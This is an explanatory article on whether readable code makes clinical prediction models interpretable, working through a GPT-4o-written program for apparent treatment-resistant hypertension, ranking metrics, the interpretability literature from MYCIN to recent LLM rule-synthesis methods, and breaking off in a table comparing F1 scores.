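# Readable program code as an explanation of clinical prediction models

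## What a readable clinical program is, with one example

A clinical prediction model is a procedure that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate something a doctor wants to know, such as whether the patient has a certain disease or how likely the patient is to die within a month. Hospitals use these models to trigger alerts, order waiting lists and choose whom to test. The model's inputs are called features. A feature can be a single entry in the record, like age, or a value computed from several entries, like the average of every blood pressure reading on file. The label is the answer the model should reproduce. For a model of deaths from pneumonia, the label is whether the patient died. For a diagnosis, someone usually has to decide the label, often a physician who reads the whole chart.

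Most recent models come from machine learning. A training procedure goes through the records of many patients with known labels and adjusts the model until its outputs closely match those labels. The developers then test the model on held-out patients, whose records were not used in training.

A readable program is a prediction model whose complete decision logic is code or rules short enough for a person to read. A black-box model has logic that nobody can usefully read, either because there is too much of it or because its owner withholds it. A random forest is a common example of a model that is too large to read. It pools the votes of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests. A doctor could read any one of the trees, but the output depends on all of them together. A ten-line formula is also a black box to the doctor if its vendor keeps it secret.

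People who build readable programs argue that a model is interpretable if people can read its logic, and that this is worth losing a little accuracy. Whether reading the logic is enough to make a model interpretable depends on what these programs look like and what a reader can learn from them.

### Branching rules and additive scores

Medicine had readable programs long before machine learning. CURB-65, a bedside score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) and an age of 65 or over. Doctors add up the points in their heads. A total of 0 or 1 usually means treatment at home, 2 suggests treatment in hospital, and 3 or more indicates severe pneumonia.

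A rule set is a readable program made of if-then conditions. The two usual forms are additive scores and branching rules, and CURB-65 contains both. Its points form an additive score, in which every condition counts regardless of the others and several weak signs can outweigh one strong one. The step from total to treatment is a branching rule, in which the patient follows one path and the others do not matter. Branching suits a fact that is important only when another fact is present. An additive score handles accumulating evidence better, though the reader has to keep a running total.

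Two different models can look nearly alike in program code. A series of separate "if" statements, each adding something to a total, is an additive score. If the programmer changes one of them to an "else if", the computer runs that test only when the previous test has failed. Some patients then get a different answer from the same thresholds and points, so a reader who overlooks the "else" will misread the model.

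### A program for apparent treatment-resistant hypertension

The example used here comes from *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (Aldeia, Herman and La Cava, 2025). It is a short function in the programming language Python. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote it over several rounds of feedback on its errors. The function is a computable phenotype, a program that determines from health records whether a patient has a given condition. "Prediction" is therefore a slightly misleading word for its output, which describes the patient's present state as the records show it, not a future event.

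The condition is high blood pressure that persists despite treatment. *Pharmacogenetics of Resistant Hypertension*, a study of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes these patients as having uncontrolled blood pressure despite taking three or more drugs for it at once, including a thiazide diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys shed salt and water). They have a higher risk of heart attack, stroke and kidney disease than patients whose pressure is under control. Doctors commonly also include people who need four or more drugs to reach their target blood pressure. The condition is called "apparent" because records cannot confirm that it truly resists treatment. A patient may not be taking the pills, or may have high readings only in the clinic.

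The reason to find these patients is to test them for primary aldosteronism. In this disease, the adrenal glands produce too much aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt and lose potassium, and blood pressure rises. *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that it affects up to about 1% of adults in the United States and describes it as highly treatable and under-diagnosed. The paper cites specialist guidelines that recommend screening patients with apparent treatment-resistant hypertension and patients with hypertension and unexplained low potassium, because primary aldosteronism may be the cause in up to 20% of them. If 70% of flagged patients have resistant hypertension, and a fifth of those have primary aldosteronism, then about one flagged patient in seven has the treatable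 disease. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary work-up, while a missed case can leave someone on four drugs for years with the cause untreated.

Both papers use the same patients, about 1,200 people under long-term care in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A study physician read each chart and assigned the labels using a 2003 national guideline, and a second physician reviewed the unclear cases. The data include more than 300 features per patient, covering demographics, laboratory results, diagnosis codes, prescriptions, blood pressure readings and counts of the word "hypertension" in clinical notes. The final program uses seven of these features.

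### The logic, and one patient scored by hand

GPT-4o's first draft was a plain branching rule. Two high readings on three drugs, or two visits on four or more drugs, gave a score of 1, and everyone else got 0. The final version is mostly an additive score, with two multiplications at the end. A separate optimizer has tuned its constants to the training data. The score starts at zero and the steps run in this order:

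| Condition in the patient's record | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Two or more high readings while on three blood pressure drugs | add 0.31 |
| Two or more visits while on four or more blood pressure drugs | add 0.28 |
| Mean diastolic pressure above 80 | add 0.07 |
| Mean systolic pressure above 140 | add 0.12 |
| More than five high readings while on two blood pressure drugs | subtract 0.16 |
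| More than five high readings while on three blood pressure drugs | add 0.02 |
| Score above 1.0 | reduce to 1.0 |
| At least one potassium supplement prescription and at least one diagnosis of low potassium | multiply by 0.45 |
| Mean systolic pressure below 130 and mean diastolic pressure below 75 | multiply by 0.77 |

All three drafts that Aldeia and colleagues publish with the program use the threshold of two visits on four or more drugs. The last draft tests each condition separately, with no "else if", so several of the amounts can apply to one patient.

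A "high reading" means 140 or more systolic or 90 or more diastolic. The Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference, use a lower threshold for hypertension, 130 over 80. Someone whose pressure stays at 135 over 85 on three drugs therefore has hypertension by the Merck definition but no high readings. If that patient also has no visits on four drugs, their score is 0.07.

An invented patient with a fuller record has had seven high blood pressure readings while on three drugs and, before that, two while on two drugs. She has made three visits since her doctor moved her to four drugs. Her mean pressure is 146 over 78. Her doctor once diagnosed low potassium and prescribed a supplement.

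Her readings on three drugs add 0.31, and her visits on four drugs raise the total to 0.59. Her mean diastolic pressure of 78 adds nothing, and her mean systolic pressure raises the total to 0.71. Her two high readings on two drugs are too few to trigger the subtraction, but her seven on three drugs add another 0.02. The total is now 0.73, and the cap does not apply. She meets both parts of the condition for the potassium step, which multiplies the total by 0.45 to give 0.33. The last step requires low averages for both pressures, which she does not have, so her score stays at 0.33.

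A reader can work all this out by hand in a minute, and can also check what would have changed the score. If another clinic had prescribed the supplement and this record didn't show it, she would have scored 0.73. The function returns only a number, so whoever installs it has to choose a cutoff above which the system flags a patient. For any cutoff between 0.33 and 0.73, the potassium step alone decides whether she gets flagged. A doctor might well find it odd that the supplement lowers her score, since low potassium is a familiar sign of the disease the screening is meant to find.

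### How accurate the program is

Because such a model has no fixed cutoff, researchers usually judge it by how well it ranks patients. The two standard measures both range from 0 to 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple meaning. Pick at random one patient who has the condition and one who does not. AUROC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the one who has it, with a tie counting as half:

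AUROC = P(score of case > score of non-case) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A program like this one can produce ties between patients, because its nine steps allow only a limited number of different scores.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all possible cutoffs. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Lowering the cutoff generally raises recall and lowers precision. In earlier work, La Cava and colleagues chose a cutoff for a different readable model of the same condition and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.62, so about seven in ten flagged patients had the condition and the model missed nearly four in ten patients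 who had it. Random guessing gives an AUPRC close to the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition.

AUPRC is a stricter measure than AUROC when a condition is rare. Suppose a model, at some cutoff, flags 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it. If 75 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the model flags 60 of them and about 93 patients without it, a precision of 39%. If 240 of the 1,000 have it, the same error rates give 192 true flags and 76 false ones, and precision rises to 72%. AUROC would be the same in both populations.

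On the 300 held-out patients, 73 of whom had the condition, the tuned program reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an AUPRC of 0.85. This AUROC means that the program ranked the case above the non-case in roughly 94% of the 16,571 possible pairs. A random forest, which Aldeia and colleagues included as an accuracy benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC of 0.90.

The readable program performed slightly worse than the forest, by 0.02 on one measure and 0.05 on the other. The confidence intervals for AUPRC overlap (0.78 to 0.91 for the program and 0.84 to 0.94 for the forest), but this does not mean the two models perform equally well. Both made predictions for the same 300 people, so a paired comparison could detect a difference that two separate intervals hide. The researchers also selected the program as the best performer among many generated in cross-validation (repeated training and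 testing on different portions of the training data), so its figures don't show how well a typical program from GPT-4o would perform.

Anyone applying the AUPRC figures to an ordinary clinic should lower them further. La Cava and colleagues drew 200 of the test patients at random, then added 100 whom expert-written rules had already marked as having resistant hypertension or hypertension with low potassium. This raised the prevalence to 24%, compared with 11% in the training data and the 7.5% they assume for primary care. They suggest that the extra cases partly explain why most of their models did slightly better on the test set than in cross-validation. The random forest had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two models is less affected than the absolute figures.

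AUROC and AUPRC don't measure whether the score is accurate as a probability. Halving every output would leave both unchanged. But the variable in the code is called "prob", and a doctor could easily read 0.33 as a one-in-three chance.

### The claim that inspection makes it interpretable

Aldeia and colleagues argue that the program is interpretable mainly because a person can inspect it, and that its instructions are clear enough for use in clinical practice. They support this with their own reading of a small set of generated programs and a count of each program's parts, which they use as a rough measure of interpretability.

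The hand-scored patient supports much of the claim. Anyone with the table and her seven feature values can reproduce her score, see which step changed it most and dispute that step, which isn't possible with a random forest. But La Cava and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had earlier set a higher standard. They use "interpretability" to mean whether a clinician can understand both how and why a model calls a patient positive or negative. The arithmetic shows how the patient's score came to 0.33, but a reader has to look elsewhere for why a diagnosis of low potassium should cut it by more than half, or why the factor is 0.45 when GPT-4o had originally written 0.5.

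The function receives "high readings while on three drugs" as a number that other code has already computed. That code has to match each reading to the prescriptions in force at the time, and the researchers filled gaps in the data with median values. A mistake at that stage would change the patient's score without changing any of the code the doctor reads.

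## Deciding what would count as an explanation

A doctor can work out by hand that the invented patient scores 0.33 and still have no idea whether 0.33 is a sensible score for her. People who call readable programs interpretable mostly treat the working-out as the explanation. Their argument rests on three claims:

1. The program is the model, so whoever reads it is not reading an approximation.
2. A person can follow every step of it.
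3. A person who can follow every step understands the model.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, which describes a method where a language model writes and revises diagnostic rules as ordinary program code. They argue that clinicians cannot reasonably rely on a system with an opaque decision process, and that rules in code make the logic explicit and open to audit. They cite MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, as an early example of the approach. MYCIN is an awkward example for their argument because its rules were readable but still hard to understand, and one of the people who worked on it spent years finding out why.

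### The program is the model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for reading the model itself. It argues against post-hoc explanations, which a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, produces after training to account for a black-box model's output. Most often, the explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so it has to be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about it on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

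An imitation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation that does use race could make nearly the same predictions, and a defendant would then be told that race was the reason. The hypertension program avoids this kind of error because its nine steps are the entire calculation that produced the patient's score.

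Rudin adds practical reasons. When the data consist of meaningful recorded facts, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 7% of seven-item forms.

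A judge who can read the model also sees what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for it. Similarly, a doctor can see that the hypertension program has no input for kidney disease. The expert-written rules that Aldeia and colleagues used for the same condition excluded patients who already had moderate to severe chronic kidney disease.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black-box model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organizations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger proposal so that the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Which models the stronger proposal rules out depends on how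 "equally" and "similar" are defined. The hypertension program ranked patients slightly less well than the random forest, and someone would have to decide whether the difference is small enough.

None of this shows that a reader knows why the rules are right, and Rudin doesn't say it does. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this debate means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin also expects an interpretable model to be more than readable. Its form should usually obey some constraint that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. One such constraint is monotonicity, which means that raising a given input can move the output in only one direction. A doctor might well want a model of resistant hypertension in which extra high readings never lower the score. The hypertension program doesn't meet that condition, because it subtracts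 0.16 from the score for more than five high readings on two drugs. GPT-4o had written this step as an addition of 0.1, and the optimizer changed it to a subtraction.

### Following every step

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguished three kinds of transparency that the word can refer to. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined and sorts its models under Lipton's headings.

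Simulatability means that a person can work from the inputs and the model through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience has limits, so no family of models qualifies automatically. A long enough rule list is less transparent than a small neural network. A large model can also require little work for a single answer. In a balanced decision tree of 1,023 nodes, each patient passes through only ten, so a doctor could check one patient's result without understanding the whole tree. The hypertension program is small and also requires little work for each patient.

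Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The hypertension program's inputs are much easier to explain than its parameters. The input "two or more high readings while on three drugs" is close to the textbook description of the disease, but nobody can explain in words what the parameter 0.45 represents.

A parameter that looks intuitive can still mislead. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The step that subtracts 0.16 may be misleading in a similar way. The program already counts high readings on three drugs, so a long run of high readings on two drugs might identify patients whose doctors had not yet tried a third. This is a guess that the code cannot confirm.

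*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines decomposability more loosely, requiring only that people can analyze the components independently. The additive steps of the hypertension program meet this definition, but the multiplications at the end don't, because their effect depends on all the steps before them. For example, the potassium step lowers a score of 0.73 points by 0.40, but a score of 0.31 points by only 0.17.

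Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a single solution, but nobody can prove anything similar about GPT-4o, which may write a different program each time it receives the same request.

Lipton advises fixing a definition before claiming that a model meets it. Simulatability is the one property that the hypertension program's makers can claim without reservation.

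### Code in plain English: the Digitalis Therapy Advisor

The claim that following every step amounts to understanding is harder to defend. Researchers ran into this problem more than forty years ago with a program that recommended doses of digitalis.

Digitalis is a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. In the 1970s a group at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which lowered its recommended dose for patients with known sensitivities. A later version could translate its own code into English. For calcium, it printed roughly this: If the blood calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add high calcium to the reasons for reduction. Otherwise, set the factor to 1.00.

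A doctor could follow this code and apply it by hand, but Swartout (1983) pointed out in *XPLAIN* that no reader could learn from it why high calcium calls for less digitalis. In a normal heart, one small area sets the pace. Digitalis and high calcium both make other areas more likely to take over, and together they can set off ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The programmer needed this knowledge to write the calcium step, but the computer can calculate a dose without it, so it never went into the code. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

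Printing more of the code would have made the explanation worse. For patients with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the English account described how the program moved the condition from one internal list to another. These record-keeping steps were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The medically important step, reducing the dose, appeared only as a "factor of reduction" of 0.67.

Programmers could write the reasons next to the code as comments, but Swartout objects that they can change the code and the comments separately, after which the two may no longer match. In the published hypertension program, the comment beside each constant records only its value before tuning.

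XPLAIN, Swartout's own system, generated the advisor's code automatically and recorded how it derived each step. It drew on one store of facts, such as that high calcium and low potassium each make stray pacemaking more likely, and another of general treatment principles. One principle was that if a drug and a finding in the patient can together cause a dangerous effect, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present. XPLAIN searched the facts for findings that fit this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step for each. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could print the chain of causes from its record.

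This record gave a reason for lowering the dose, but not necessarily for lowering it by a particular amount. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical weights the reasoning required. The hypertension program has no such record for its rules or its numbers. An optimizer produced its 0.45 because that value improved the ranking of the training patients.

### MYCIN's tetracycline rule

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules from human experts. William Clancey, a member of the project, later built GUIDON, a program that used these rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes how little students could learn from the rules.

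One of the rules, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," is about as readable as a program can be. It has one input and one threshold, and anybody can apply it in a second. Yet Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over it for some time, knowing what all the words meant but not seeing why the rule was correct.

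Several steps are missing between the child's age and the advice. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bone and is deposited there, which turns the permanent teeth dark. This is an undesirable change in the body, so doctors avoid the drug.

A doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth also knows when to break it. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, stained teeth are the lesser harm. A doctor who has only the rule can't make that judgment, because its wording leaves open that the drug is deadly to children. Knowing the reason also helps in judging the age threshold, which Clancey's 1993 recollection gives as 7, not 8. A doctor who knows about the teeth can see that a year either way makes little difference, which the rule alone doesn't show.

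The missing steps have no natural end, since one could go on to ask how the drug binds to bone and soon be discussing chemistry. Clancey argues that an explanation can stop once it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable. Some rules hardly need a reason, such as MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant.

Other conditions look like medical evidence but are not. MYCIN's rule linking alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis requires the patient to be over 17. Age is not a risk factor in this rule. The developers assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the condition so that the program would not have to ask about alcoholism in children. A reader may follow the rule perfectly and still misunderstand the purpose of the age condition.

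A reason can satisfy people and still be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful. By 1993 Clancey had come to see a justification more as a record of design decisions, including what had been wrong with the previous version, than as objective proof that a rule is correct. Clancey had also come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends partly on the practices of the people who use it.

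The hypertension program's potassium step is harder to explain than the tetracycline rule, because even its makers are unsure of the reason for it. Aldeia and colleagues write that the step probably relates to bias in how they sampled patients for the training data. If they are right, the step reflects one data set rather than the human body, and a hospital whose patients come to it in a different way should consider deleting it.

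### Whether medicine needs the reasons

Doctors often work without reasons of this kind. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Some philosophers conclude that testing a model carefully matters more than explaining why it works, and that choosing a less accurate model for its simplicity puts patients at risk. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses one such position, reliabilism, as an alternative to post-hoc explanation.

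The comparison with drugs is fair up to a point. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital measures, prescribes and keeps records, so good results in Pennsylvania are weaker evidence for Ohio than those of a drug trial would be. Grote treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalizes, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. Defenders of interpretable models add that patients benefit only from what doctors do with an output. A slightly less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors are better at judging when to follow it, but only a study of doctors could establish that they are.

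Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and disputes that there is an important black-box problem. Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as making sure that a model does not discriminate, and that they can often pursue those aims directly. For example, the hypertension program uses neither race nor sex, so someone checking its code for discrimination would find nothing to object to. But when Aldeia and colleagues tested it on separate groups of patients, its AUPRC was worse for Black women and white women. Reading the code would not have revealed this gap, some of which could come from differences in how common the condition is in each group.

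Direct testing works for problems that somebody thinks to test for, but a person reading the code can also notice one that nobody was looking for, such as the potassium step.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that our understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, rather than by the model's complexity. On this view, a model can teach us about a disease only if its links to the disease are well studied, however simple or complex the model is. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the state of the patient. A readable rule that added 0.3 for a portable machine would be just as poorly linked to the disease, but a doctor could see the rule and ask for the evidence. Sullivan's point therefore counts against treating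 readable code as an explanation of the disease, but the code is still useful because each line is a claim that someone can check.

### Four questions, and who asks them

When people ask for an explanation of a patient's score, they may want to know any of four things.

| Question | What it takes to answer it | Can a reader answer it from the hypertension program's code? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model compute? | The steps and the patient's values | Yes, given the seven feature values |
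| Why this rule? | Medical knowledge, or facts about the training data | No |
| Why trust it for this patient? | Results for similar patients, and knowledge of what the model ignores | Only the second part |
| What would change the answer? | The output for altered inputs | Yes |

Readable code has less of an advantage than it seems to on the last question, what would change an answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish a program from the function it carries out, meaning the output it gives for each possible input. Knowing the function is enough to answer this question, and anyone who can run a black-box model can investigate its function by changing one input and running it again. Reading the code is still quicker and shows all the thresholds at once.

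The answer can also be true but unhelpful. If the invented patient's mean systolic pressure fell from 146 to 140, her score would drop from 0.33 to 0.27. Losing the record of her potassium prescription would change the score far more, though it would not affect her health. Three of her inputs are running counts of past readings and visits, which can't fall, so better treatment would not remove the points they have already added.

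In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the digitalis program and ask questions aloud. Some asked about the method, such as how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, which it did because the patient was about to have surgery, and surgery can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Participants also asked what the program's wording meant. When prompted to enter whether a patient's kidney function was stable, one wondered if "stable" included kidneys that were abnormal but not getting worse. The trials were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis, but people with medical training did ask for reasons as well as steps.

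The hypertension program also has the problem of meaning. A doctor can follow the line about visits "while on four or more drugs" without knowing whether it counts a drug the patient never collected from the pharmacy.

A recent study suggests that practicing clinicians care less about a model's steps than the makers of readable programs assume. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in how to use an output and what to do about it in their normal work. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also built their own sense of how systems behaved by trying them in practice. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and reported little legal or organizational support when an output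 was uncertain or wrong.

Sixteen people in one country can't represent clinicians in general, and the interviews were about AI decision support as a whole, not readable programs. Still, the result fits the four questions. A clinician deciding whether to test a patient for primary aldosteronism needs to know whether to trust the flag for that patient. Knowing why the rule exists helps when the patient is unusual, and the arithmetic matters mostly when the score looks wrong.

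Developers always need the arithmetic because they use it to find errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organizations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Developers also have to ask why each rule is there, since they are the ones who can remove it.

Mingels and Penders did not interview patients or regulators, so those groups' questions have to be inferred from their situations. A patient is likely to ask why the doctor trusts the result in her case and what would change it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, worry that doctors who rely on black-box systems cannot share the basis of a decision with the patient. A readable program removes part of that obstacle, but a doctor who can only recite the potassium step has little to share. A regulator is concerned with everyone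 the program will be used on, and so would ask whether it can be trusted for different groups of patients, including those the developers did not study. A regulator would also want the reason for each rule and a way to reproduce the outputs, however the law defines an explanation.

### A test for the reader

Someone who has to judge a readable program can go through the four questions with a real patient's chart:

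1. Work out the score by hand, starting from the chart and not from the feature values that other code has prepared.
2. Change one value, predict the new score, and run the program to check.
3. For each rule, describe a patient for whom a doctor should ignore it, and say why.
4. Find the program's results for patients like this one, and list the facts in the chart that it ignores.

Describing the exception is the hardest part, and the best check on whether the reader understands a rule or can merely apply it. Anyone who knows about the teeth can easily describe an exception to the tetracycline rule, but nobody else can. A doctor should ignore the hypertension program's first rule, about high readings on three drugs, if the patient has not been taking the pills, because then the drugs have not failed. To say who should be exempt from the potassium step, a doctor would have to know what the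 step is for. Until the developers can supply a reason and evidence for it, the doctor can calculate the step's effect but has no basis for deciding when to accept it.

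## Producing a readable program from patient data

How a rule got into the program partly determines whether anyone can give a reason for it. An expert may have taken it from a guideline, a search procedure may have found it in patient records, or a language model may have generated it based on medical texts in its training data. Methods that obtain rules in these ways differ in how accurate their programs are and in how much they record about where each rule came from.

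### Rule lists and integer scores

The older methods fix the form of the program and then search for the best program of that form. One such form is the rule list, a chain of "if" and "else if" conditions in which the first condition that applies gives the answer. Finding the best list is hard even when the list is short, because there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five conditions from 200 candidates, and each choice can be put in 120 orders.

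Bayesian Rule Lists, which Letham and colleagues introduced in 2015 with a model of stroke risk, starts by treating short lists as more probable than long ones. It then looks for the lists that are most probable given the patient data. CORELS, published in 2018, minimizes a single quantity:

training error + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. CORELS discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them could be the best, so it can prove that its final list is the best available. It produced the three-rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS. The proof covers only lists built from the conditions the developer supplied, though. Developers usually divide measurements into a few ranges beforehand, and if the cuts for systolic pressure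 fall at 125 and 150, CORELS can't find a rule that uses 140 as its threshold.

Integer scores add up whole numbers of points, as CURB-65 does. Developers traditionally fitted a regression model and rounded its coefficients, while the newer methods RiskSLIM and FasterRisk search for good whole-number coefficients directly. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, object that such scores can still contain terms like +5 and −3, which people under time pressure may add up wrongly. They also point out that these methods choose among inputs that somebody has already prepared. None of them would use "high readings while on three drugs" unless a person had created that column first.

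### Formulas that trade error against complexity

Symbolic regression searches over formulas, adjusting their structure and constants together. FEAT, which La Cava and colleagues used on the hypertension patients' data in 2023, keeps a population of candidate models. Each candidate consists of a few small expressions, which a logistic regression combines into one output. In every generation, FEAT makes altered copies of the candidates and swaps pieces between them. It then favors candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity.

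Suppose one candidate has 6 parts and an error of 20%, another has 12 parts and an error of 15%, and a third has 14 parts and an error of 17%. The 14-part model can be discarded because the 12-part model is both smaller and more accurate. Someone then has to choose between the 6-part and 12-part models by deciding how much extra error a shorter formula is worth. For resistant hypertension, La Cava and colleagues arrived at a six-feature model. Brush, a symbolic regression system from 2026, also balances error against complexity.

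These searches don't use the meaning of a feature's name, but a language model can. If a developer renamed "potassium" to "column 17", CORELS and FEAT would find the same models.

### Synthesize, execute, debug, instruct

In the newest methods, a language model writes the program, which then runs without the language model and always gives the same output for the same inputs. The language model receives sample patient records during development, so a hospital that uses an outside provider has to think about privacy at that stage.

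GPT-4o wrote the hypertension program in a loop that Aldeia and colleagues call "synthesize, execute, debug, instruct":

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the condition and a list of the features with their meanings, and writes a Python function that returns a probability for each patient.
2. The loop runs the function on the training patients.
3. If the function crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.
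4. If the function runs, GPT-4o receives its performance figures, with up to ten false positives and ten false negatives, and revises the function.

For each misclassified patient, GPT-4o receives the features that the program already uses and a random selection of others, so it may detect something the program ignores. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, and the version that did best on the training data becomes the final program.

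The loop uses at most 200 examples, in ten rounds of 20 patients. Physicians still have to label every chart in the training set, however, because the loop can find false positives only by comparing the program's outputs with the labels. The method therefore reduces the need for labeled data by less than Aldeia and colleagues suggest.

The researchers tried prompts with and without a detailed definition of the condition. For resistant hypertension, the detailed prompt contained almost exactly the two-condition rule that GPT-4o wrote as its first draft, so the core of the program seems to have come from the experts who wrote the prompt. The potassium step appeared later, during the rounds of feedback, which may be why it is not as easy to justify as the main rules.

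Detailed prompts led to more accurate programs, and the loop improved the programs even when the prompt lacked the definition. In cross-validation, the GPT programs had a somewhat lower AUPRC than the best conventionally trained models. On held-out patients, the best program from the loop performed about as well as FEAT's model, and better after the optimizer had tuned the program's constants.

### Medical Heuristic Learning

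Xu and colleagues give the language model more information before it writes the program. Their method, Medical Heuristic Learning (MHL), begins with two "probes". The statistical probe records each feature's distribution in the training data, how often it is missing, and how strongly it is associated with the label. The knowledge probe prompts the language model for each feature's likely direction of effect, a medical rationale, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence, based only on the column names and a description of the task. The language model then writes the first version of the program from the results of both probes.

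In each later round, the language model receives all the earlier versions of the program, the reasons it gave for them, and two separate samples of training patients. The first sample contains patients that the current version gets wrong. The second contains patients that the previous version got right but the current one gets wrong, because a fix for one group of patients can cause errors in another. The prompt allows only small edits, such as changing one or two thresholds or adding or removing at most two rules.

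MHL keeps every version of the program that passes its basic checks, even if it is no better than the previous one. At the end, it picks the version that does best on a separate validation set, whose results the language model never receives. This is safer than choosing by training performance, as Aldeia and colleagues did, because a program revised to fit certain patients tends to score well on those same patients.

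In one run with 3,000 critical care patients, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the positive cases but only about 15% of the negative ones. MHL selected the tenth version, which was better balanced. The stored versions and reasons resemble the record of design decisions that Clancey came to see as a justification. But the language model writes these reasons, and MHL's checks do not establish that they are medically correct.

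### Why the F1 scores are misleading

Xu and colleagues tested MHL on predicting depression from substances in the blood, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. With ten training cases, MHL reached an F1 score of 0.623, compared with 0.411 for CORELS. Most of this gap comes from how F1 is calculated.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

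TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so correctly identifying people without depression does not directly raise a program's F1. The test set had 500 people with depression and 500 without. A program that labels everyone positive, without using any information about the patients, gets 500 true positives, 500 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is 1,000/1,500, or 0.667, which is higher than MHL's score.

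On balanced data, a program can also raise its F1 by flagging more people at random. If it flags a fraction f of 500 people with the condition and 500 without, it produces 500f true positives, 500f false positives and 500(1 − f) false negatives, so F1 = 2f / (2f + 1). The table compares several programs with random flagging at the same rate, which is calculated from each program's average sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the program does not flag).

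| Model on UK Biobank | Share flagged | F1 | F1 if flagging at random | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS, 10 training cases | 40% | 0.411 | 0.44 | 0.478 |
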